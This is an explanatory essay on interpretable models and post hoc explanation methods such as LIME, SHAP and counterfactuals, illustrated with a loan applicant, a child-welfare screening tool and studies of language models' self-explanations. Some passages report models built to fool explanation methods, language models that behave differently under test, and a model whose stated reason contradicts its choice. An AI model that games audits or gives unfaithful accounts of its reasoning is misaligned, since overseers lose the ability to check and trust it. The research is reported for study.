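Noise is the main reason simple models can predict about as well as complex ones. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness or job loss. That limits how accurate any model can be, and many different models come close to the limit. With a finite number of past loans, a lender cannot tell which of them is best. If these good models are numerous and varied, and if a simple model can closely approximate most complex ones, some of the good models will be simple.

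The effect is much weaker when a complicated rule determines the outcome without noise, as with a black box's own outputs. So a simple model loses accuracy when it imitates a black box, even though another simple model, fitted directly to the loan records, may do as well as the black box.

An operator with noisy data therefore has good reason to look for a readable model before buying an opaque one. But it also has to admit that the data did not determine which model it chose. Two equally accurate scorecards may give Miriam different results, and the lender picked the one that refused her. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives several short rule lists from the same COMPAS data, each built to satisfy a different definition of fairness, with accuracy ranging from 58 to 65 per cent. Anyone can read the lists, but a court would still have to decide which definition to use.

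### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a statistical tool to help screen reports of possible child neglect. The staff who take the calls decide whether to send an investigator, and the tool gives them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The late 2018 version is a form of logistic regression, so it is a weighted sum like a scorecard, but with many more lines. The county owns the tool and has published reports on how its developers built it.

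Critics could therefore make specific objections. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that county records mostly cover people who use public services, so they include a family that uses the county's clinic but not one that pays for private therapy. She also said that the tool predicts what officials and callers do, rather than harm to children. In 2023 Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised factors that never expire, such as whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail, so a parent can do nothing to lower that part of the score.

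Another dispute is about race. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that if staff had always followed the tool, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The staff's actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. The tool's defenders answer that without it, staff would use much of the same information, but less consistently.

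People could have these arguments without a post hoc explanation method, but being able to read the model did not settle them. The two sides disagree about which facts a county may count against a family and what the county should try to predict. Staff saw only the score, not the factors behind it, so the model was still a black box to the people who used it, even though researchers could read it.

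### Who would sell a readable model?

Rudin sees profit as the main obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers learned that three rules are enough. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, whom Guillaud (2026) quotes in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, likewise argues that no one will pay for a few conditions they can apply in their head. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. Some firms may not need such a payment. SCHUFA published its points and can still sell scores, because its customers need its data.

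Operators also worry that people will game a model they can read. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should reward only changes that make someone more creditworthy. Her argument is reasonable for changes like paying off debt, but much less convincing for fraud checks, which often rely on clues that a fraudster can easily avoid. If a tax office announced that it examined every claim above 5,000 euros, many people would soon claim 4,990 to avoid being examined. The office could still use a readable model and show it only to auditors and courts.

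The third difficulty is size. Any set of boosted trees can be rewritten as one decision tree, but that tree may be enormous, so choosing a method known for readability doesn't guarantee a readable model. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because deeper ones can have hundreds or thousands of branching points. A GAM with 200 curves raises the same problem, because a reviewer can inspect any one curve but can't keep the whole sum in mind. Experimenters have also found that even small readable models don't always help people as much as expected.

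### Should the law require readable models?

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Kayser-Bril called for much the same rule in late 2026. Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many such decisions, with exceptions, such as when building one is impractical.

The hard part is deciding what counts as equally accurate. The rule would exclude the black boxes on the FICO contest data but nothing on most of the TabArena datasets, because the boosted trees are usually more accurate there, though sometimes perhaps by very little. Lawmakers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the amount should differ between a phone contract and a cancer scan. They would also have to limit how many rules or inputs an interpretable model can have, or providers could call almost any model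 interpretable.

A provider selling a black box also has little reason to look hard for a readable model. Rudin's milder proposal partly addresses this by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. A provider could still make a half-hearted attempt, but it would risk embarrassment if a university or competitor with access to similar data then built a more accurate readable model.

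## How are complex models explained after the fact, and how reliable are the explanations?

If an operator cannot find a readable model that is accurate enough, it can keep the black box and explain each output with a separate method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list three of these post hoc methods: LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. They cite the Bank of England's 2024 survey, in which SHAP was one of the two methods that British financial firms used most. None of the three requires anyone to follow the model's calculation. Miriam's second lender could apply them all to its 500-tree model by running it many times on altered versions of her application.

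The methods measure different things, and much of the trouble with them comes from people reading more into the result than the method measured.

### LIME fits a simple model nearby

LIME is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain a single output of any model. The software works in four steps:

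1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the input. For a loan application it changes the numbers a little, for a text it leaves out words, and for a photograph it greys out patches.
2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the black box's outputs.

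The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy and Ω(g) is a penalty for making g complicated. The closeness weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width that the user chooses.

The width can change the explanation. Suppose the boosted trees give Miriam 40 points with her four inquiries, and would give her the same with three, five or six, but 60 points with two. If LIME uses only copies with three to five inquiries, it fits a flat line, and inquiries appear not to matter. If it gives equal weight to copies with two to six inquiries, the best line falls by 4 points per inquiry. Miriam would expect from that line to gain 8 points by getting down to two inquiries, when she would actually gain 20.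 The software is working correctly in both cases, but a straight line can't describe a jump.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words for any one text, so they already knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. They acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation when a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. The software can measure how well LIME's simple model fits the complex one, and an operator who passes on an explanation without checking the fit does not know whether it is reliable.

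### SHAP shares out the difference from the average

SHAP uses a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The method starts from the average output, adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. Because the change can depend on which inputs were added before, SHAP averages each input's change over every possible order.

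The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

A model might score applicants on two inputs, income and debts, and give an average score of 50. For one applicant, knowing only her income gives an expected score of 60, knowing only her debts gives 45, and knowing both gives her actual score of 40. The two inputs can be added in either order, so each order counts for half.

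| Order | Change from income | Change from debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 60 − 50 = +10 | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Debts, then income | 40 − 45 = −5 | 45 − 50 = −5 |
| Average | +2.5 | −12.5 |

The two shares add up to −10, the gap between her score and the average. If a bank put them in a letter, she would probably conclude that her debts hurt her and her income helped a little. But once the calculation includes her debts, including her income as well lowers the expected score by 5 points. The +2.5 for income averages this loss with a gain, so it does not describe what income does in her actual situation.

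Attributions that add up exactly appeal to anyone who has to account for a whole decision. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley's method is also the only way to attribute an output to its inputs that meets four reasonable conditions: the shares must add up, inputs that contribute equally must get equal shares, an input that contributes nothing must get zero, and an input's share for the sum of two models must equal the sum of its shares for each model.

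The formula is unique only once someone has defined v(S), and there are two common ways to do this. To work out the expected score when only income is known, the software has to fill in the debts, either from applicants with similar incomes or from all applicants. Drawing from all applicants can create impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old who has held a bank account for 20 years. Drawing from similar applicants can give credit to information the model doesn't use. If a model ignores postcodes but people in some postcodes earn more, knowing the postcode changes the expected score, so the explanation attributes part of the decision to the postcode. Some SHAP software chooses between the two methods by default, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches* notes, so users may not realise that a choice was made.

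The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twelve inputs have 4,096 possible subsets and 20 have more than a million, so most software estimates the shares from a sample. If the model is a simple weighted sum and its inputs are independent, the shares can be calculated directly. Lundberg and Lee show that each input's share is then its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

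American lenders used a very similar method long before SHAP. For a scorecard, the shortcut amounts to subtracting the average points on each factor from the applicant's points, which is how a lender in Ohio could pick the reasons for refusing Miriam. SHAP extends this method to models that nobody can add up by hand, but the lender still has to choose a comparison group, and the reasons depend on that choice, as Miriam's did.

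### Counterfactual explanations search for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as something people could use to understand a decision, contest it or do better next time, without learning how the model works. The computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

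λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real input, y′ is the result they wanted, and d measures how far the altered input x′ is from x. The software raises λ until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

Somebody has to decide how to compare a change in one input with a change in another. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people usually differ on it. Suppose Miriam would get the loan either with two inquiries instead of four, or with an income of 36,000 euros instead of 30,000. If the median absolute deviation is one inquiry and 8,000 euros, the distances are

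inquiries: 2 / 1 = 2

income: 6,000 / 8,000 = 0.75

so the bank would tell her about her income. If it compared the raw numbers instead, 2 would be smaller than 6,000, and it would tell her about the inquiries. Both statements are true. She might find it much easier to stop buying things on account than to get a 20 per cent raise, but neither formula takes that into account.

A poor choice of distance measure can produce nonsensical explanations. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average predicted grade. With a simple distance measure, one answer changed a student's earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, and another changed a student's average from 2.7 to 8.4. With the measure they recommend,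 the answers changed only exam scores and race. The network would have predicted an average grade for one Black student if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white.

That explanation exposed the network's bias. But the white students' explanations included only exam scores, so a white student would have had no reason to think the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

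Even with a single distance measure, a search for counterfactual explanations can reach different answers depending on where it starts, and a bank may prefer to offer several. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) counted the possible explanations on a public set of German credit data with 20 facts about each applicant. For a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

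### The methods often disagree

Suppose the second lender runs both LIME and SHAP on Miriam's application. LIME ranks inquiries first, then her new card, then her income. SHAP ranks inquiries first, then her address, then the card. They share two of their top three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3, but only one input has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined these measures and several others after asking 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement. Twenty-one of them had often run into disagreements in their own work. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one method's explanation and against it in another's.

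Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four sets of data, using eight models. The methods were LIME, SHAP and four that rely on the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. On data about 4,937 American defendants, with only seven inputs, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has more inputs, and even more on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words the same rank.

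For photographs, LIME and SHAP had 95 per cent of their most important patches in common. But the rankings of individual pixels from two of the gradient methods had almost no correlation (0.001).

Some of this disagreement is less alarming than it looks, because the methods do not all measure the same thing. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient always agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. It always disagreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value. This is expected, because the gradient measures how much a small change in a feature such as income would matter, while the product measures how much the current income contributes. If a bank labels both results "importance", they can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct.

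Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When people did choose, they often picked the SHAP method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. A bank using such a model would be less likely to produce two letters with conflicting explanations. Agreement would not show that the explanations were right, because two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

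Explanations can also change when the model changes, even if most decisions stay the same. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which is another model built from many trees, on the same medical data. The models agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even for a patient on whom they agreed. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, as the FICO contest showed, so the difference is not necessarily a fault in SHAP. But a bank that replaces its model may have to give Miriam new reasons for the same refusal. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression. If a bank changed models, an applicant who had spent a year following its advice might well find that the advice no longer applied.

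Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast cancer data, where it was 96 per cent accurate, and another on the same data with the diagnoses shuffled at random. The second model had learned nothing about diagnosis, but its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from the first model's, so a doctor who saw only the explanations would not know which model to trust.

### An attribution does not say what would happen next

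In the example with income and debts, an input had a positive share even though it lowered the score in the applicant's actual situation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of problem affects a whole family of methods.

In the simplest case, a model uses only one input, such as income. Suppose it gives Miriam 40 points and the average is 50. The attributions have to add up to the difference, so income gets −10. Two models can both produce these numbers but respond differently to a small raise. In one, the score rises with income around Miriam's level, so the raise would help her. In the other, the score falls around her level and rises again at higher incomes, so the raise would hurt her. Income gets −10 in both models, so the attribution can't show whether she should ask for a raise.

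The theorem covers any method with two properties. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average. Linearity means that if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one. Now suppose somebody uses such an attribution to test whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given person, for example whether its score rises with income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

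specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the test detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how often the test correctly reports that it is absent. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both methods reach the limit in the formula, so without knowing more about the model, nobody can be sure that a test based on the attribution does better than guessing.

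The theorem's main condition is that the type of model can represent functions made of straight pieces joined together, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not hold for linear models, where the attributions identify the model's behaviour correctly.

In the theorem, sensitivity and specificity refer to the least favourable model of the given type, which training might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond to this objection in two ways. They show that even for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also tested real networks on eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's actual output. Then they checked whether someone could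 have used the attributions to predict if raising the input would raise the output, and if the input mattered at all in that case.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On image data, no method did noticeably better than chance. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but the experiments used neural networks, so they do not settle how SHAP would perform on the second lender's boosted trees.

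People do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and others took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain entry rules had no effect on patients' measured survival. A small change to the income example shows why this does not follow. If knowing both inputs gave a score of 35 instead of 40, income would add 10 points when it came first and subtract 10 when it came second. Its share would be exactly zero, even though it moved the expected score by 10 points each time.

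Customers can make the same mistake when they read letters from companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a driver that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30 per cent and location 20 per cent. These percentages do not establish that a clean record would save the driver more than moving house would, though a driver might reasonably read them that way.

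### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues think that people should decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model enough times to find out. They give a formula for testing whether the output changes by at least ε when an input rises by up to δ. If the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, n random trials will detect such a change with a probability of at least

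1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report a change that is not there. With L = 1, a change in output of 0.01 and a change in input of 0.05, the bracket is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Five trials are then enough for a 92 per cent chance, since 0.6⁵ is about 0.08. If ten inputs can change together, the same chance takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The output of boosted trees can jump, so the formula does not apply to them. But inquiries come in whole numbers, so the second lender can run Miriam's application with zero, one, two and three inquiries. These four runs show exactly how the current model responds when everything else stays the same, which no attribution is guaranteed to do. For questions about one or two inputs, a lender has little reason to infer the answer from SHAP when it can get it by running the model.

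Another response is to ask for less detail. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility proof, showing that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated. It also proves that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed where single-input attributions fail. In the example with income and debts, we can tell without averaging over orders that the pair together lowered the score by 10 points. The applicant would get a more reliable statement but would not learn how much either input contributed.

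*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model can behave, beyond what the output already reveals. This is a stricter standard than faithfulness. "The bank refused you because your score was below the limit" is faithful, but Miriam learns nothing from it. Similarly, the gradient of a model that moves in steps, like the boosted trees, is zero almost everywhere, which is true but doesn't help someone find the next step. For an operator who wants explanations to help with prediction, informativeness matters more than faithfulness alone.

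### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A model's owner can deliberately make after-the-fact explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex, using data on 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German borrowers. They designed these models so that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important. This is possible because both methods explain a model using its outputs for artificial inputs, which can differ from its outputs for real people.

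This resembles the case of the language models that behave differently under test, except that here a person planned the deception. It is also easier to catch, because someone who submitted real applications and counted the refusals by race would see at once that race decided every outcome. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation, but counting refusals would still be a more direct way to find the discrimination than using a better explanation method.

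Bordt and colleagues argue that a model's owner does not need to cheat to get a convenient explanation. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which everybody wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, such as a refused loan that the customer may contest. In the loan case, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the exact model. Each choice can change the explanation, and the options may all be legitimate. With more than 100 true counterfactuals for one applicant, the bank can send the one least likely to cause trouble, and no outsider could call it false.

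Bordt and colleagues also argue that a check by an outside examiner would not make the explanations useful. The examiner would have to be able to run the model to find out whether the explanations match it at all, and an examiner who can do that can look for discrimination directly, without the bank's explanations. They conclude that post hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations, because the explanations can make an arbitrary decision look objective.

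The argument is strong for examiners, but it does not account for the applicant. Miriam cannot run the model, so the bank's explanation may be all she has. She can still learn something true from a counterfactual the bank chose, and it may expose an error in her data. An examiner can also verify it easily by entering the changed application and seeing whether the model approves it. A SHAP value of −12.5 cannot be tested this way because it does not correspond to any result the model would produce. Regulators therefore have good reason to favour counterfactuals over attributions when the parties are opposed, provided they do not take the bank's choice of counterfactual as proof that nothing else mattered.

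Regulators could also reduce the bank's freedom by fixing the method, settings and comparison group in advance. Bordt and colleagues accept that sensible defaults exist for some settings but see no principled way to choose among methods. A rule can still be useful without being uniquely correct. Accountants can choose among several defensible ways to value inventory, for example, but it still helps to require them to use the chosen one consistently.

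Cryptography can help enforce such a rule. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) present *ExpProof* as a direct response to Bordt and colleagues. The bank first publishes a sealed commitment to its model, as in the scheme Kroll and colleagues proposed for benefit decisions. With each explanation, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran an agreed explanation method correctly on that model. The customer learns nothing else about the model, but the bank can no longer use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or adjust the settings until it likes the result.

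The proof guarantees that an explanation was calculated correctly, but the explanation can still be misleading. A bank could seal a model like those that Slack and colleagues built and truthfully prove that SHAP had found nothing wrong with it. The theorem about attributions would also still apply. The method stops a bank from tampering with explanations, but not from designing its model around the explanation method.

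Another way to remove the gap is to make the explanation part of the model. Eisenberg and colleagues do this by using a weighted sum for each case as the prediction itself, so there is no separate black-box output that the sum could misrepresent.

### Where the methods help: finding faults

Developers usually want to know the truth about their own models, so the objection about conflicting interests mostly does not apply to them. They can also check what an explanation suggests by changing the model or the data and testing again.

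Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages in old internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word was in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The model's accuracy fell to 57 per cent on ordinary websites about the two subjects. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the original test (89 per cent) but higher on the websites (69 per cent).

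Anyone who chose by test accuracy alone would therefore have picked the worse model. Volunteers with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after seeing explanations of each model's predictions for a few messages. Other volunteers improved the worse model by marking words it should ignore, in three rounds that took less than 11 minutes in total.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so the model learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

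| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also very easy to recognise, because LIME highlighted a patch of snow, which is obviously not part of a wolf. A highlighted "length of residence" in a loan decision would be harder to judge. Still, 13 more students spotted the cue, and a developer who suspected it could confirm it in minutes by showing the model a husky in the snow.

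## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Ribeiro and colleagues asked their students whether they trusted the wolf detector, but did not ask them to predict how it would classify the next photograph. Other researchers have since tested this directly by showing people a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and asking them to guess its output for another input. If the people who saw explanations guess right more often, the explanations have made the model more predictable to them. Researchers call a model simulatable when people can predict its outputs well.

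The test has two common forms. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the model's output for new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and its output, then predict what the model will do if that input changes. Miriam would be doing counterfactual simulation if the bank explained her refusal and then asked her whether the model would approve her with two inquiries.

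*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates how the test can expose a bad explanation. Someone asks a language model whether dolphins swim, and it answers yes, explaining that all aquatic animals swim. That person would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If the model says they don't, its explanation was misleading, even if it sounded sensible. The test doesn't require knowing what the model actually computed, whereas measuring faithfulness does, which is why faithfulness is so hard to measure.

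### Students, film reviews and incomes

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first simulation tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations. In some earlier tests, people predicted the model's output on the same case that the explanation described. This is too easy with a method like LIME, whose explanation can include the model's estimated probability. People could also do well by guessing the correct answer, because a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on new or altered cases, chosen so that the model was wrong half the time.

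The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would rate a film review as positive. Others predicted whether a second network would classify a person as earning more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each student first made predictions without explanations, then made them again for the same cases with explanations from one of five methods.

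LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting the model's output on income data by 11 percentage points (plus or minus 9), from an average of about 71 per cent. On film reviews it added 1 point. A method that points to a similar stored example added 9.5 points in counterfactual tests, from about 63 per cent. No other change in accuracy was clearly different from zero, even when students saw explanations from several methods at once.

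The two successes are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, and at the usual significance threshold about one in 20 would look like a success even if no method worked. The students also always made their first guesses without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. But the study was small enough that it could have missed real benefits from the other methods.

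Individual cases suggest why some explanations work. One review began as "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME's explanation gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", which were still in the altered version, so students could infer that the rating would stay positive. With LIME or the stored example, five of six guesses were right, up from three of six. For another review, one method gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the condition for a positive rating. The altered version dropped that word, so the explanation did not apply to it.

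The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A regulator that asked bank customers whether their refusal letters were clear would therefore learn little about whether the letters helped customers predict anything.

### Heat maps for wolves, leaves and foxes

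For images, feature attributions are usually heat maps that highlight the pixels or regions that mattered most. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six ways of making these maps on 1,150 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanations. Each person took part in only one version of the experiment, so practice from another version could not make the explanations look more helpful.

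One task repeated the wolf and husky experiment, this time with the comparison group that Ribeiro and colleagues had lacked. In another, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that the participants could not tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. To check whether any picture with bright patches would help by making people pay attention, Colin and colleagues gave one group heat maps that had nothing to do with the model. These are the shares of correct predictions in the last round:

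| Task | No explanation | Irrelevant heat map | Best of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

The last column overstates how much explanations help, because it shows only the best of six methods. Over all three rounds, three methods clearly helped in the wolf task and three in the leaf task, but none helped in the fox task. The fox task tested whether people could understand a good model's failures, which are what an operator would most like to predict.

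The likely reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not which feature of that part. A highlighted patch of snow needs no further explanation, but a highlighted fox's ear could mean that the model relied on the ear's length, shape or colour.

Colin and colleagues also measured the methods' faithfulness by deleting the pixels that each heat map ranked highest and recording how far the model's score fell. Some of the methods that did best on this measure were the least useful to people. Either the measure is poor or a heat map can be faithful and still too hard to interpret. Either way, a provider that reports a high faithfulness score has not shown that the explanations will help anyone predict what the model will do.

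### A readable model of apartment prices

The previous experiments tested explanations of black-box models. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead tested whether people do better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a simple weighted sum of facts about each apartment. The model used either two facts or eight, and only some people saw the weights. All versions gave the same rounded price for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

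People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its prices. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that readability can make a model more predictable. But the benefit depended on the model being very small. People who saw all eight weights of the larger model predicted its prices less accurately than people who saw none. SCHUFA's table has twelve lines, so it may also be too long to help, although someone working through it at home has more time than a participant who has to estimate a dozen prices in a row.

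The model was also faulty because it added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms 700,000 dollars higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Everyone could see this strange combination of rooms, but in the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not.

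Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, but disappeared again when the researchers warned people that an apartment was unusual. The benefits office could easily adopt either remedy, by asking caseworkers to record their own view of a claim before seeing the system's output, or by flagging claims that look unlike those the system learned from.

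The researchers themselves had used the weights to predict the fault. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit this. Being able to read the model helped them find its weakness, but it hindered people who were working through one case after another.

### Can a language model's own explanation predict its next answer?

The easiest way to explain a language model's answer is to ask the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to leave, and explain their answers. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted what each of the 18 would answer for a similar real case that differed in one or two facts. They made these predictions with and without the explanation.

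Every model's explanations helped, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. A rise from 95 to 100 per cent is worth more than a rise from 50 to 55, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33 per cent. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

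Predictors kept roughly nine-tenths of this gain when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The predictors seem to have learned mainly what a sensible judge would consider in such a case, and only a little about the particular model. Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have some information about themselves that outsiders cannot see.

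Explanations helped on average, but between 5 and 15 per cent of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that explanation. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one (a 6 per cent gain) and most on diabetes diagnoses (43 per cent).

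No people took part in that study, and people may benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result about its readers is still worth knowing:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
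| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Accuracy rose by about 14 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance, while confidence rose a lot. One volunteer read an explanation that compared postal workers with more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that was directly relevant to the new question.

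Language models that took the same kind of test improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on how capable they were. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. This is a serious problem for the newer research, which mostly uses models as predictors because they are cheap. Its results may apply to an operator who has software monitor other software, but they are weak evidence about Miriam.

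With that limit in mind, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) is useful for choosing an explanation format. It used one language model to predict how three small ones would answer questions about short passages. An explanation that named the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 percentage points to the accuracy of these predictions, while naming the most influential word added almost nothing. When another model rewrote the attribution as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. A short justification that the model wrote after its answer added 3 to 4 points, and step-by-step reasoning written before the answer added 18 to 24.

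The reasoning may work partly because it helps the predictor solve the question, regardless of which model is answering. One model's reasoning improved predictions of that model by 24 points and predictions of the others by 18. In the earlier experiment, step-by-step reasoning was no better than a short justification, so its advantage may depend on the task.

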